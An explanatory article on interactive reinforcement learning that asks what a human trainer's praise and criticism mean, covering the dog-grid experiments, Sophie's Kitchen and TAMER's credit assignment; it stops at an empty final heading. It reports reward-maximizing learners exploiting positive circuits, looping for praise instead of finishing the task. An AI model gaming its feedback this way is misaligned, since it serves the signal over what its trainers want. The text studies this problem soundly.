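# Human trainer feedback as a forward-looking signal in interactive reinforcement learning

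## How an agent learns from a person's praise and criticism

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person teaches a program or robot, called the agent, while it is at work. The trainer watches the agent's actions and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent adjusts its behaviour in response. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child. Trainers have since taught agents to play Tetris, balance a pole, cook in a simulated kitchen and take part in a text-based online social world.

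In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation (points in a game, for example, or a penalty for each second lost), and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When nobody has written such a rule, or nobody can, a human trainer's praise and criticism are the agent's only evidence of how it is doing. Trainers don't need to know how to program or be able to do the task themselves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform as well as the athlete but can still give helpful comments.

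Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible by pressing two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. The robot moved around a grid of 30 cells about every 800 milliseconds, and the shortest route took 19 moves. The experimenters told the trainers that faster pressing meant a stronger signal and that the robot could cope with small delays, but not what the keys were worth or what to reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had trainers use a slider to rate every move of a virtual dog learning to cross a small grid. The scale ran from −50 to 50, with labels from a mild electric shock and scolding up to praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero. Other systems take their signals from speech, gestures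 or brain activity.

Whatever the channel, the agent receives only a number, with no indication of which action it refers to. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and their physical robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a button press could refer to a decision between six and 24 steps earlier. Silence is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cederborg and others in which some trainers were told that silence would count as approval and others that it would count as disapproval. The agent did well only if it interpreted silence the way its trainer had been told it would. The hardest thing to determine is what the number measures, and stating that problem exactly takes some vocabulary.

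### The vocabulary, and a corridor to try it on

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor with three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a goal just beyond cell 2. It can step toward the goal or away from it, but stepping away in cell 0 leaves it where it is. Every step gives a reward of −1, wherever it leads, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal.

The agent's *state* (s) is its situation at a given moment, here the cell it occupies. Its *action* (a) is the step it takes. Its *policy* (π) is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *reward* R(s, a) is the number it receives for a single step, here always −1. This task is *episodic* because it ends at a goal or a failure and then restarts. In a *continuing* task, the agent keeps collecting reward without such breaks.

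A sensible agent should care about more than the next step, and the *return* G expresses this. It is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 only the next reward counts. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, follow the field in calling an agent with γ near 0 myopic and one with γ near 1 farsighted. The effect of γ also depends on the length of a step. Knox and Stone mention a system with γ = 0.99, which sounds farsighted, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its weight. In the corridor γ is 1, so the return is the sum of all the rewards along the walk.

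Two functions give the return that an agent can expect. The *action value* Q is the return expected after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. The *state value* V is the return expected from a state when following π from the start:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

V^π(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q^π(s, a)

In the upper formula the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P; in the lower one it runs over the available actions. The *advantage* is the difference between the two values, and it measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average:

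A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The best policy in the corridor is to always step toward the goal. Its total reward is −1 from cell 2, −2 from cell 1 and −3 from cell 0. The other action values follow from these. For example, stepping away from the goal in cell 1 gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in cell 0, where the best remaining total is −3, so the action's value is −4.

| Cell | V | Q toward | Q away | A toward | A away |
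|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

In cell 1, both moves give the same immediate reward of −1. The difference of 2 between their values comes entirely from later rewards, so it depends on γ. It shrinks to 0.375 at γ = 0.5 and to 0 at γ = 0, where an agent that received only the step rewards would have no reason to prefer either move.

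A trainer now watches the agent in the corridor and can press one key for praise and another for criticism. Nearly any trainer would praise the agent in cell 1 for stepping toward the goal and criticize it for stepping away. The immediate penalty is 1 for both moves, so the trainer must be drawing on something about the rest of the walk. Being a cell nearer the goal is an immediate effect of the move, but cell 2 is better than cell 0 only because fewer steps remain.

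### What the trainer wants and what the agent maximizes

An outside observer would score the corridor task with a penalty for each step, but the agent never receives that penalty. It receives key presses from the trainer, and someone has to decide how the agent should use them.

Knox and Stone therefore separate two objectives. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants, and the agent has no direct access to it. The *learning objective* is the quantity that the agent's algorithm maximizes, and the designer chooses it. One natural choice is the sum of all future signals from the trainer, which treats the person as a reward function. Knox and Stone call a policy that maximizes the return "MDP optimal" (for Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and rewards described above) and one that best achieves the trainer's aim "task optimal". These policies are not necessarily the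 same.

In the corridor, an agent can maximize praise without ever reaching the goal. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step toward the goal and nothing otherwise, and the agent maximizes the undiscounted sum of praise. Walking from cell 1 to the goal earns 2 and ends the episode, but moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns 1 every second step forever, so an optimal agent does that instead. If the designer sets γ to 0 and the trainer gives feedback in the same way, the agent compares +1 for moving toward the goal with 0 for moving away in each cell, and walks straight to the goal.

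It would be odd to blame the trainer for the shuttling, because the presses were a reasonable comment on each step. They misled the agent only because its learning objective added them up. Knox and Stone conclude that designers should choose a discount factor that suits the signals people actually give, rather than expect people to fit their signals to the algorithm. They acknowledge that trainers have some flexibility, since they can follow instructions and adapt to the agent, but doubt that this will be enough to make every design work.

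In MacGlashan and colleagues' formulation, the trainer has a target policy in mind, and the agent tries to recover it from the feedback. A target policy is narrower than a task objective. A trainer may want a robot to reach the water without having settled on a route, and may be glad of a route they hadn't thought of.

### Five readings of one key press

Researchers have attached at least five meanings to a trainer's signal. For the agent in cell 1 they predict different numbers:

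| Reading | Signal for "toward" | Signal for "away" |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | −1 |
| Action value, under the best policy | −2 | −4 |
| Advantage, for an agent that already follows the best policy | 0 | −2 |
| "That is what I would have done" | 1 | 0 |
| A message about what to do next | "carry on" | "turn round" |

If feedback is interpreted as immediate reward, the trainer stands in for the reward function and rates each step in isolation. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) writes this as f(s, a) = R(s, a) and notes that it is convenient because the trainer never has to think about future rewards. Immediate reward works well for specifying the task, since a farsighted agent that receives −1 for every step will find the shortest path by itself. But it does not describe the trainer who praised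 one move in cell 1 and criticized the other. Feedback labeled as immediate reward can also involve foresight. The paper describes such feedback as a reward for entering a state, based on how desirable the state is, and if cell 2 is desirable because it is next to the goal, the trainer is already taking the future into account.

**Action value.** On this reading, the signal rates the step together with what the trainer expects to follow from it, which Zhang and colleagues call a rating "with respect to some forecast of future behavior". Taken literally, this fails in the corridor, because the action values in cell 1 are −2 and −4, and a trainer reporting such values would never press the praise key. Only the gap between the values matters, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that their way of updating a policy still works if the trainer's signal equals Q minus any quantity that does not depend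 on the action. If that quantity is −3 in cell 1, the signals become +1 and −1, which match the praise and criticism keys. TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's signal and picks the action with the highest prediction, likewise needs only the ranking of the actions to be right. When γ = 0, Q equals R, so the literature describes the same learned numbers both as a reward function and as action values.

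An advantage signal compares an action with what the agent currently tends to do, so a trainer can praise a step by a clumsy agent but give no feedback for the same step by an agent that has mastered it.

**"That is what I would have done."** The trainer checks the action against their own choice and approves if the two agree. Shah and colleagues code this as 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. It asks for no arithmetic about the future. Any foresight went into the trainer's own policy beforehand, and the signal is only as farsighted as that policy is. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of Advise, a method that treats each signal as a label, right or wrong, from a person who labels correctly with probability C. If an action in some state has collected Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action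 is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.9, the agent's estimate of the probability that an action was right is 0.9 after one net approval and about 0.99 after two. A second press therefore makes the agent surer that the action was right, but does not mean the action was twice as good. With Knox and Stone's keys, by contrast, more presses meant a stronger reward. The classification of these methods is not settled, though, and Zhang and colleagues place Advise among those that treat feedback as reward.

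**Feedback can be a message about what to do next.** In the other four readings, it refers to a step already taken. Najar and Chetouani use this difference to separate two kinds of advice, feedback on past actions and guidance about future ones. A trainer with only a praise key and a criticism key can't show which kind is meant. A trainer who sees the agent turn back into cell 0 and then face the right way may press praise to mean "yes, go on", and an algorithm that credits the press to the previous move will reward the retreat. Trainers also have a practical reason for trying to send guidance through the praise key. The published version of *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* notes that evaluative feedback never names the best action. In a corridor with two moves, criticism of one points to the other, but in a grid with four moves it leaves three candidates.

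The list reflects a more general disagreement about what people think they are doing when they reward a learner. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, contrasts evaluative feedback as reinforcement, which shapes a reward-seeking learner, with feedback as communication. Immediate reward fits the reinforcement view, and "that is what I would have done" fits the communication view. Action value and advantage are harder to place, because they are reinforcement learning quantities that a person might use simply to comment on a choice.

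If the trainer presses the praise key in cell 1, that is evidence against the immediate-reward reading. It is consistent with the other readings, including advantage as long as the agent is not yet walking straight to the goal. Telling those readings apart takes other observations. If trainers praise a step from a poor agent and criticize the same step from a good one, the signal is more likely to be an advantage than an action value. A second-best action should earn a middling score if the signal is an action value, and a plain "wrong" if it marks agreement with the trainer's own choice. This can be tested in a grid but not in the corridor, where the agent has only two moves. If presses tend to come before the move they concern, the trainer is giving guidance, whatever the label on the key.

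## What people respond to when they reward a learner

### Praise for a move not yet made

Trainers often use a reward button to show the learner what to do next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, observed this in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 moves, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt. The robot used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values by trial and error, and treated the player's signals as ordinary reward, with a discount factor γ of 0.75.

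Eighteen people played. At any moment, a player could drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The experimenters described both general and object-specific rewards as feedback and told players that they could not give Sophie instructions.

Many players gave instructions anyway. A player who means an object reward as feedback should attach it to the object the robot has just used, but eight of the 18 players did so with fewer than half of their object rewards. The experimenters also counted rewards given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot was facing it. A sensible attempt at baking the cake passes through that situation only at the very start, so the robot had done nothing there to deserve praise, and the reward could only mean "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one such reward.

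Of the five readings of a signal, only the message about what to do next fits those presses. Because the count is of people, it doesn't show what share of all the presses were guidance. The interface may also have encouraged guidance, since clicking on an object is much like pointing at it. Players used object rewards less as the session went on, and many said in interviews that these rewards did not seem to be working. They were right, because the algorithm ignored the object and credited every reward to the robot's last state and action.

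Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot to take guidance as well as reward, and ran a second user study. They report significant improvements in learning on several measures, and MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page describes faster and more effective learning by an agent built around these habits. In a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) used the same game to question whether human reward is compatible with the reward signal that standard algorithms expect. They point to the anticipatory rewards and to people giving more praise than criticism. In later work, people used the evaluation channel less for encouragement when they had a separate button for motivating the robot, which suggests that some of the praise was encouragement and that a separate channel can make the reward signal cleaner.

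### Praise that nobody meant the learner to add up

A trainer who praises a finished move may intend the praise as an incentive (reinforcement) or as information (communication). The incentive view has a long history in psychology, and *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares the tendency to repeat what is positive to gravity in physics. If the learner has only one choice to make, such as whether to press a lever, both intentions lead to the same feedback, so a test to distinguish them has to involve a sequence of moves.

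*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes such a test, in which a virtual dog moves on a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left and should reach a house at the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog should stay out of.

Suppose a trainer praises every correct step, including the step out of the garden, and scolds every wrong one. The dog can then go up, up and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to where it started. In six steps it collects four praises and two scoldings. This is a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that brings more praise than criticism each time round. If every praise is worth p and every scolding −p, it takes only a little arithmetic to see which dogs would fall into it. On the last path tile before the house,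 going in earns p and ends the episode. Repeating the circuit forever from that tile earns

p(−1 − γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) / (1 − γ⁶)

At γ = 0.9 this is about 1.89p, so a dog that maximizes praise never goes home. At γ = 0.8 it is only 0.12p, and the dog goes home.

A learner that treats the signals as information would behave differently. Ho and colleagues model it in their later journal paper as one that works out which policy the trainer has in mind:

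P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

Here π\* is a candidate for the trainer's target policy, and P(π\*) is the learner's prior probability for it. Each factor in the product is the probability that a trainer with that target would send the signal fᵢ after action aᵢ in state sᵢ. This grid has 2,592 candidates, one for every way of assigning a move to each tile outside the house. After one trip round the circuit, the learner has evidence that four of its moves were right and two were wrong. Going round again only confirms this, and the praise itself has no value to the learner.

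Trainers need to remove positive circuits if they mean praise as an incentive, but not if they mean it as information. They can do this by praising the intermediate steps less or by scolding harder.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Mechanical Turk rated all 24 single moves available from the tiles, each made by a different dog. The rating slider ran from a mild shock to a few treats, coded as −1 to +1. Ratings for the six-step circuit summed to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 people. For the journal paper, the researchers also computed how a learner with γ = 0.99 would behave if it maximized each person's ratings. It would end up in a loop for 38 of the 39 people.

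Trainers might give such ratings and still intend them as incentives if they believed that dogs live in the moment, since a dog that ignored future rewards would never exploit a circuit. To check, the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, and 35 of the 39 participants said it would. This answers only part of the objection, because someone may think a dog would prefer the whole sequence without believing it could plan to accept two scoldings to get the praise.

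The wording of the scale was another possible weakness, because a shock or a biscuit is a natural incentive while scolding and praise are natural messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half used a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half used only scolding and praise of different strengths. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the first group contained a positive circuit, as did feedback from 35 of the 40 in the second.

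The evidence is weaker when people train one dog over time. Thirty-seven people trained a dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance, and on the last day the dog walked the circuit. The total was still positive, at +0.67, but only 24 of the 37 people gave a positive sum. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog had seven perfect days before it walked the circuit, and the average total of +0.19 was not reliably different from zero. Trainers had praised correct steps less as the dog improved but had not stopped, so they were moving slowly toward what a designer of incentives would do. Ho and colleagues point out that a trainer who wanted to discourage the circuit could easily have made the total negative.

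The researchers then ran three experiments, with 180 participants each, in which people trained learners that did respond to feedback. Each participant trained one type of learner for ten game days of at most ten steps each. Two types inferred the target policy, and four maximized the feedback. Of these four, two planned ahead using a map of the grid and two learned by trial and error. One learner in each pair started with high expectations of moves it had not tried. Before the first of these experiments, the researchers ran the same learners with simulated teachers to make sure that ten days were enough.

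| Learner | Simulated teacher who scolds errors and rewards only the arrival at the house | Simulated teacher who praises each correct step | Human trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the target policy | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |
| Maximizes the feedback | Learns the task | Mostly fails | Keeps to the path but mostly fails to finish |

The simulations show that the reward-maximizing learners could be taught, but people failed because they kept praising the steps along the way, and the learners kept returning for more praise. Among these learners, those that were better at collecting reward tended to be worse at the task. The main result was the same when the dog was replaced with a four-year-old boy who had to walk to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

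The trainers also had a chance to notice the problem and correct it. They did not cut praise for intermediate steps more when the learner was exploiting it in any of the three experiments, and in the first they gave slightly more to the learners that planned ahead. This best answers the worry about dogs that live in the moment, because the trainers could see the animal going round in circles. In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, players gave up on object rewards once they seemed useless and gave more ordinary rewards as they came to think these were helping. Perhaps people can tell that a feedback channel has no effect more easily than they can tell that a learner is using it in a way they didn't intend. The trainers also saw at most a hundred steps, which may have been too few to recognize that a learner was maximizing reward.

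These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people give feedback as a reward for a farsighted learner to maximize. They are compatible with feedback that means "that is what I would have done". They are also compatible with feedback that reflects an action's value or advantage, provided the learner compares the signals in each state instead of adding them up over time.

These experiments don't show that all trainers give feedback the same way. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their ratings, 15 fell into a cluster that praised correct moves and criticized wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and criticized steps into the garden. (The 2015 paper used a different measure of distance between people and put 17 in each cluster.) Only five of the 16 had left out the house when they described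 the task in their own words beforehand, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the group. These trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and saving the rest for later, or they may have expected the dog to learn about kinds of tile. Their feedback is closest to immediate reward, a judgment of the tile itself. It makes a poor incentive because a dog maximizing reward could walk back and forth on the path.

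Research on people teaching and punishing other people supports the same conclusion. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that carries a message but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that does leave them worse off. These expectations matter here because a trainer's signals depend on what the trainer believes will work. Learners can also make inferences about a teacher. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by Meyer and others in which people took praise as a bad sign when they thought the teacher already knew their ability.

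### When the trainer says nothing

If feedback is information, its absence can be too. Some trainers use silence deliberately as part of their teaching strategy. An algorithm that treats signals as numbers has to give silence some value, usually zero, and the same one for every trainer. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) proposed two algorithms that instead treat feedback as discrete messages whose meaning depends on both the behaviour the trainer wants and the trainer's teaching strategy.

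What an agent should infer from silence depends on the trainer's habits. A trainer who criticizes 90% of wrong moves and praises only 10% of right ones stays silent after 10% of wrong moves and 90% of right ones. If the agent thought a move equally likely to be right or wrong, this trainer's silence should raise its estimate that the move was right to 0.9. If the trainer instead praises 90% of right moves and criticizes only 10% of wrong ones, silence should lower the estimate to 0.1. An agent that scores silence as zero learns nothing from it in either case.

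The agent can work out the trainer's habit from the feedback. If it has made a dozen mistakes and the trainer has criticized nearly all of them, the trainer almost certainly tends to stay silent when the agent does well, so the agent can go back and count earlier silences as approval. This work led to Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), which MacGlashan and colleagues describe as treating feedback as probabilistic evidence about a policy, with additional parameters that the agent can learn. Ho and colleagues cite the 2014 work among studies in which people found machines easier to teach when the machines interpreted feedback as signals.

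This approach assumes that feedback means "that is what I would have done," so its success supports that reading only indirectly. Its success does count against treating a signal as a quantity with a fixed value, because the same silence can mean opposite things. It does not show how far ahead a trainer looks, since a trainer of either kind might have thought through the next twenty moves or might be checking each move against a list.

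### Foresight, or comparison with a known right answer

People often confuse two accounts of how trainers judge an action. In one, trainers consider the action's consequences, so their feedback would change if the consequences changed. In the other, they only check whether the action matches what they would have done. Both kinds of trainer praise a step toward the goal and criticize a step away from it, and neither intends the praise as a reward for the learner to accumulate. A result that rules out feedback as an incentive is therefore not evidence that trainers look ahead.

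Ho and colleagues' task could hardly have shown foresight in trainers, because the experimenters told them that the dog should stay on the path, keep out of the garden and go into the house. That instruction settles the right move on almost every tile. A trainer could follow it without thinking about what the dog would do next, because the instruction already took the dog's later moves into account.

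In the corridor from the previous section, the advantage of stepping away from the goal is −1 in cell 0 and −2 in cell 1. A trainer who weighs consequences should therefore criticize the mistake in cell 1 more strongly, while a trainer who checks each move against the right one would criticize both equally. Testing for this difference requires a scale on which people make fine distinctions, and they may not make many. In the first dog experiment, 79% of the responses on a continuous slider were within 0.05 of one of the five labelled points.

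If trainers' praise reflects foresight, it should increase as the agent approaches the goal, because action values do, rising from −3 to −1 in the corridor. A trainer who is only checking for agreement has no reason to praise the last correct step more than the first. In the experiment with 37 trainers, praise for the intermediate steps grew toward the house by about 0.06 per step on a scale from −1 to +1. In the longer experiment with 41 trainers, the increase was about 0.02 and not statistically significant. In one of the three interactive experiments, people training maximizing learners favoured the later steps more than people training inferring learners did. Together, these results are weak evidence for foresight, and trainers might also become more enthusiastic near the finish for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

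Second-best actions offer a better test. In MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual-dog experiment, trainers tended to praise the first step of a detour if the dog had been behaving badly and to criticize the same step if it had been doing well. If they had been judging the step against a fixed right answer, they would have responded the same way both times. They must at least have been comparing the step with what the dog usually did, and they needed some idea of where the detour led to see it as an improvement. But the dog had shown them its usual behaviour beforehand, and they had watched it take whole routes to the goal, so they may have recognized the route without working out the consequences.

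Brain recordings give some support to the idea of a quick comparison. Poole and Lee describe error-related potentials, electrical signals that arise when a person makes or sees a mistake, with a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later. That leaves very little time to think through the rest of a task, which suggests that the observer already had an expectation and noticed a mismatch. The expectation itself could still come from careful thought about the future.

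In a more direct experiment, a researcher could keep the right move the same and change only how much harm a wrong move does later, for example by putting a pit at the far end of the garden. Only a trainer who weighs consequences should criticize the first step into the garden more when the pit is there. Researchers could also use a task with several good solutions, such as Sophie's Kitchen, where the robot can add the eggs or the flour first. A trainer who has settled on flour first and is checking for agreement would criticize a robot that reaches for the eggs, while one who cares whether the robot can still make the cake would let it continue.

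A trainer may compare a move with what they would have done, or judge it by where it leads. Either kind of trainer may be good enough for an agent that learns only from the next signal, because both rank the better move higher in situations the trainer understands. But when the agent does something the trainer had not planned, a trainer who only compares will mark it wrong even if it is an improvement, so the agent can learn no more than the trainer's own way of doing the task. A trainer who looks ahead can approve a move they would never have thought of, as long as they can see where it leads.

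## How TAMER predicts the trainer's signal and acts on it

An agent that collects a trainer's praise as reward can go in circles to get more of it, as the dog experiments showed. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids this because it only predicts the trainer's next signal for each action and never adds signals up over time. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced the first version for Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second and a trainer can comment on every move. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended it to tasks too fast for a trainer to comment on every action.

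Knox and Stone write the trainer's signal as a function H(s, a) of state and action, and the agent's learned estimate of it as Ĥ(s, a). The algorithm has three modules. Credit assignment determines which recent actions a signal refers to, supervised learning fits Ĥ to the credited signals, and action selection picks the action with the highest Ĥ. The pseudocode below follows the 2009 version with a linear model, which multiplies each numerical feature of the state and action by a learned weight and adds the results to get a prediction.

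```
w ← 0                                  (weights of the model)
window ← empty                         (features of recent steps)
repeat once per time step:
    h ← trainer's signal since the last step
    if h ≠ 0:
        F ← sum of c_i × f_i over the steps i in window
        error ← h − w·F
        w ← w + α × error × F
    s ← current state
    a ← the action with the highest w·features(s, a)
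    take action a
    add features(s, a) to window; drop steps too old to earn credit
```

Here c_i is the share of credit that step i receives, f_i holds that step's features, and α is the step size, which sets how far one signal moves the weights.

### Sharing one press among several steps

By the time a trainer presses a key, a fast agent has already moved on. Knox and Stone assume that each signal is aimed at a single past step and that the agent doesn't know which one. They choose a probability density f for the trainer's delay and give each step the probability that it was the target:

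c_i = ∫ f(x) dx, from t_(i−1) to t_i

Step i began t_i seconds before the signal and ended t_(i−1) seconds before it. The steps' shares of the credit add up to 1. The density of the response delay is always zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody can respond faster than that.

Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds, the delay is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and a +1 arrives just as a step ends. That step gets no credit because it began only 0.2 seconds ago. The three steps before it each get one third of the credit, since each covers 0.2 of the 0.6 seconds in the delay range. Older steps get none. If the +1 arrives halfway through a step instead, the four steps before that one get one sixth, one third, one third and one sixth.

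Knox and Stone used this method in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and they modeled the trainer's delay as spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A press at the end of a step therefore gave 0.25 of its credit to the previous step and 0.375 to each of the two before that. They did not need to divide credit this way in Tetris.

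The shares can enter the learning in two ways. In the 2009 algorithm, they weight the features, so the three steps in the first example become one blended sample with the label +1. If the three steps have no features in common, the model's weights all start at 0, and α is 0.3, a single press raises the estimate for each step to 0.1. In the version in Knox and Stone's 2014 article, each step is a separate sample and the shares divide the signal among the labels, so each of the three steps gets +1/3. If the trainer presses the key at the end of every step through a stretch of good behaviour, each step in the middle of the stretch receives +1/3 from each of three presses, for a total of +1.

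Some credit always goes to steps the trainer wasn't judging. Knox and Stone concede that the assumption that feedback has a single target will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because credit is spread over recent steps. A bad step just before a good one gains some undeserved praise, which it keeps until the trainer criticizes it on another occasion.

Misplaced credit caused more trouble on a physical robot. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) taught a wheeled humanoid called Nexi to move in relation to an object that the trainer could carry. Nexi started visibly turning a moment after it chose to turn, so it could credit praise for the old movement to the new one. The researchers made the time steps much longer, 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for moving forward or staying still, so that the trainer had time to see each action and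 respond to it. Most failed sessions happened because the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras. The trainer kept rating Nexi's response to the object's real position, while the robot recorded those ratings against the last known position. The researchers solved this by adding an audible alarm.

These adjustments don't help when a press refers to the next action, as presses often did in Sophie's Kitchen. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) added a second channel for such presses in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*. While the robot carried out one action, it said aloud which action it planned next, and the trainer could praise or criticize that plan with an extra pair of buttons. A second credit window matched those presses to the announced action and the state the robot expected to be in. Both kinds of sample went into the same model, so a trainer could stop a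 harmful action before the robot had ever taken it. The paper describes a prototype and does not compare training with and without the extra buttons.

### Learning the model

Once the signals have been credited, the agent learns to predict them by ordinary supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. Each example's input is a state and action, and its answer is the credited signal. What the agent learns from one press depends on how the designer describes the situation. For Tetris, Knox and Stone used 22 features of the board, including the height of each column and the number of covered holes, and described a placement by how it changed them. If a trainer criticizes a placement that leaves a hole, the predicted signal also falls for every other placement that leaves one. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to tasks whose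 states take far more numbers to describe.

Nexi's model had only two features, the distance and the angle to the object. It predicted the signal for an action by averaging the labels from the most similar past situations in which the robot had taken that action. The model moved each label closer to zero the further its situation was from the current one. Without this, a few harsh criticisms early on could have made the robot avoid an action in every situation.

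Training is short and the steps are small, so the estimates may never reach the trainer's true values. This does no harm as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H.

Knox and Stone update the model only when the trainer gives feedback (h ≠ 0), because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have stopped training. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further, and the agents kept playing with what they had learned. This rule keeps silence from changing a finished policy, but it also discards anything a trainer means by staying silent.

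TAMER gives recent signals more weight than old ones because Knox and Stone expect trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, add that trainers usually have a set of acceptable policies in mind, which may shrink when the agent does better than expected or grow when the trainer gets bored. Updating the model a little after each signal produces this weighting. Suppose an action has its own weight, α is 0.2, and the trainer praises the action ten times with +1. The estimate rises from 0 to 0.89. If the trainer then starts criticizing the action with −1, the estimate falls to 0.51, 0.21 and −0.03, turning negative after three criticisms. A plain average of all the signals would need eleven. However, new feedback can also overwrite lessons that were still right.

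### Choosing an action, and the two senses of "value"

The agent uses the model to choose the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) in its current state. Tetris agents work out the board that would result from each possible placement, so in a sense they look one move ahead. But they score each placement only by the signal they predict for it, ignoring any later signals.

Ĥ learns from the trainer's signals, so it is a model of reward. Because TAMER's discount factor is 0, Ĥ is also an action-value function. Both are true whatever the trainer has in mind, even if the trainer reports only the reward of −1 for each step in the corridor from the first section.

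To be useful, Ĥ also has to rank actions in the same order as the task's long-term action values. If the trainer praises steps toward the goal and criticizes steps away from it, the agent acts as if it plans ahead, although it does no planning. The case for TAMER depends on whether real trainers' signals rank actions this way, which is an empirical question.

### The claim that trainers already look ahead

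Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that the agent maximizes immediate reward on the assumption that the trainer is "already taking each action's long-term implications into account". In 2009, they called this a key insight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it, and the agent has to work out which of them deserve the credit. An attentive trainer can judge an action's long-term effects and respond within moments, so the agent only has to account for the trainer's reaction time.

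They did not test the claim. *Design Principles* puts the same idea first in a list of conjectures, and Knox and colleagues say none of these has been tested experimentally. In their example, a checkers player makes a move that loses no pieces immediately, but a trainer who knows the move leads to a bad position will criticize it anyway. The researchers add that they do not mean the trainer's mind contains a numerical estimate of value.

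Later papers sound more confident. In 2012, Knox and colleagues wrote that trainers consider long-term effects, so each reward is a complete judgment on recent actions. The following year they listed this as one of the two insights behind TAMER. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2018) returns to more careful wording, describing the idea that people give feedback on the return rather than the reward as a premise. It also adds a second channel for socially unacceptable actions. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted effectiveness among those that a second learned model allows.

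In his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, Knox framed the problem as finding the learning objective that best leads an agent to do what the trainer wants. This framing does not depend on the claim that trainer feedback is forward-looking. Knox compared TAMER's fully myopic objective with others that give more weight to future reward.

The early user studies measured how well the agents played, so they don't show what the trainers were thinking. Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents, and the agents learned in far fewer games than programs that learned without a trainer. This result is consistent with trainers foreseeing the consequences of each move, but experienced Tetris players, who know that covered holes are bad, could criticize a placement on sight and train the agent just as well.

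### Where the method breaks

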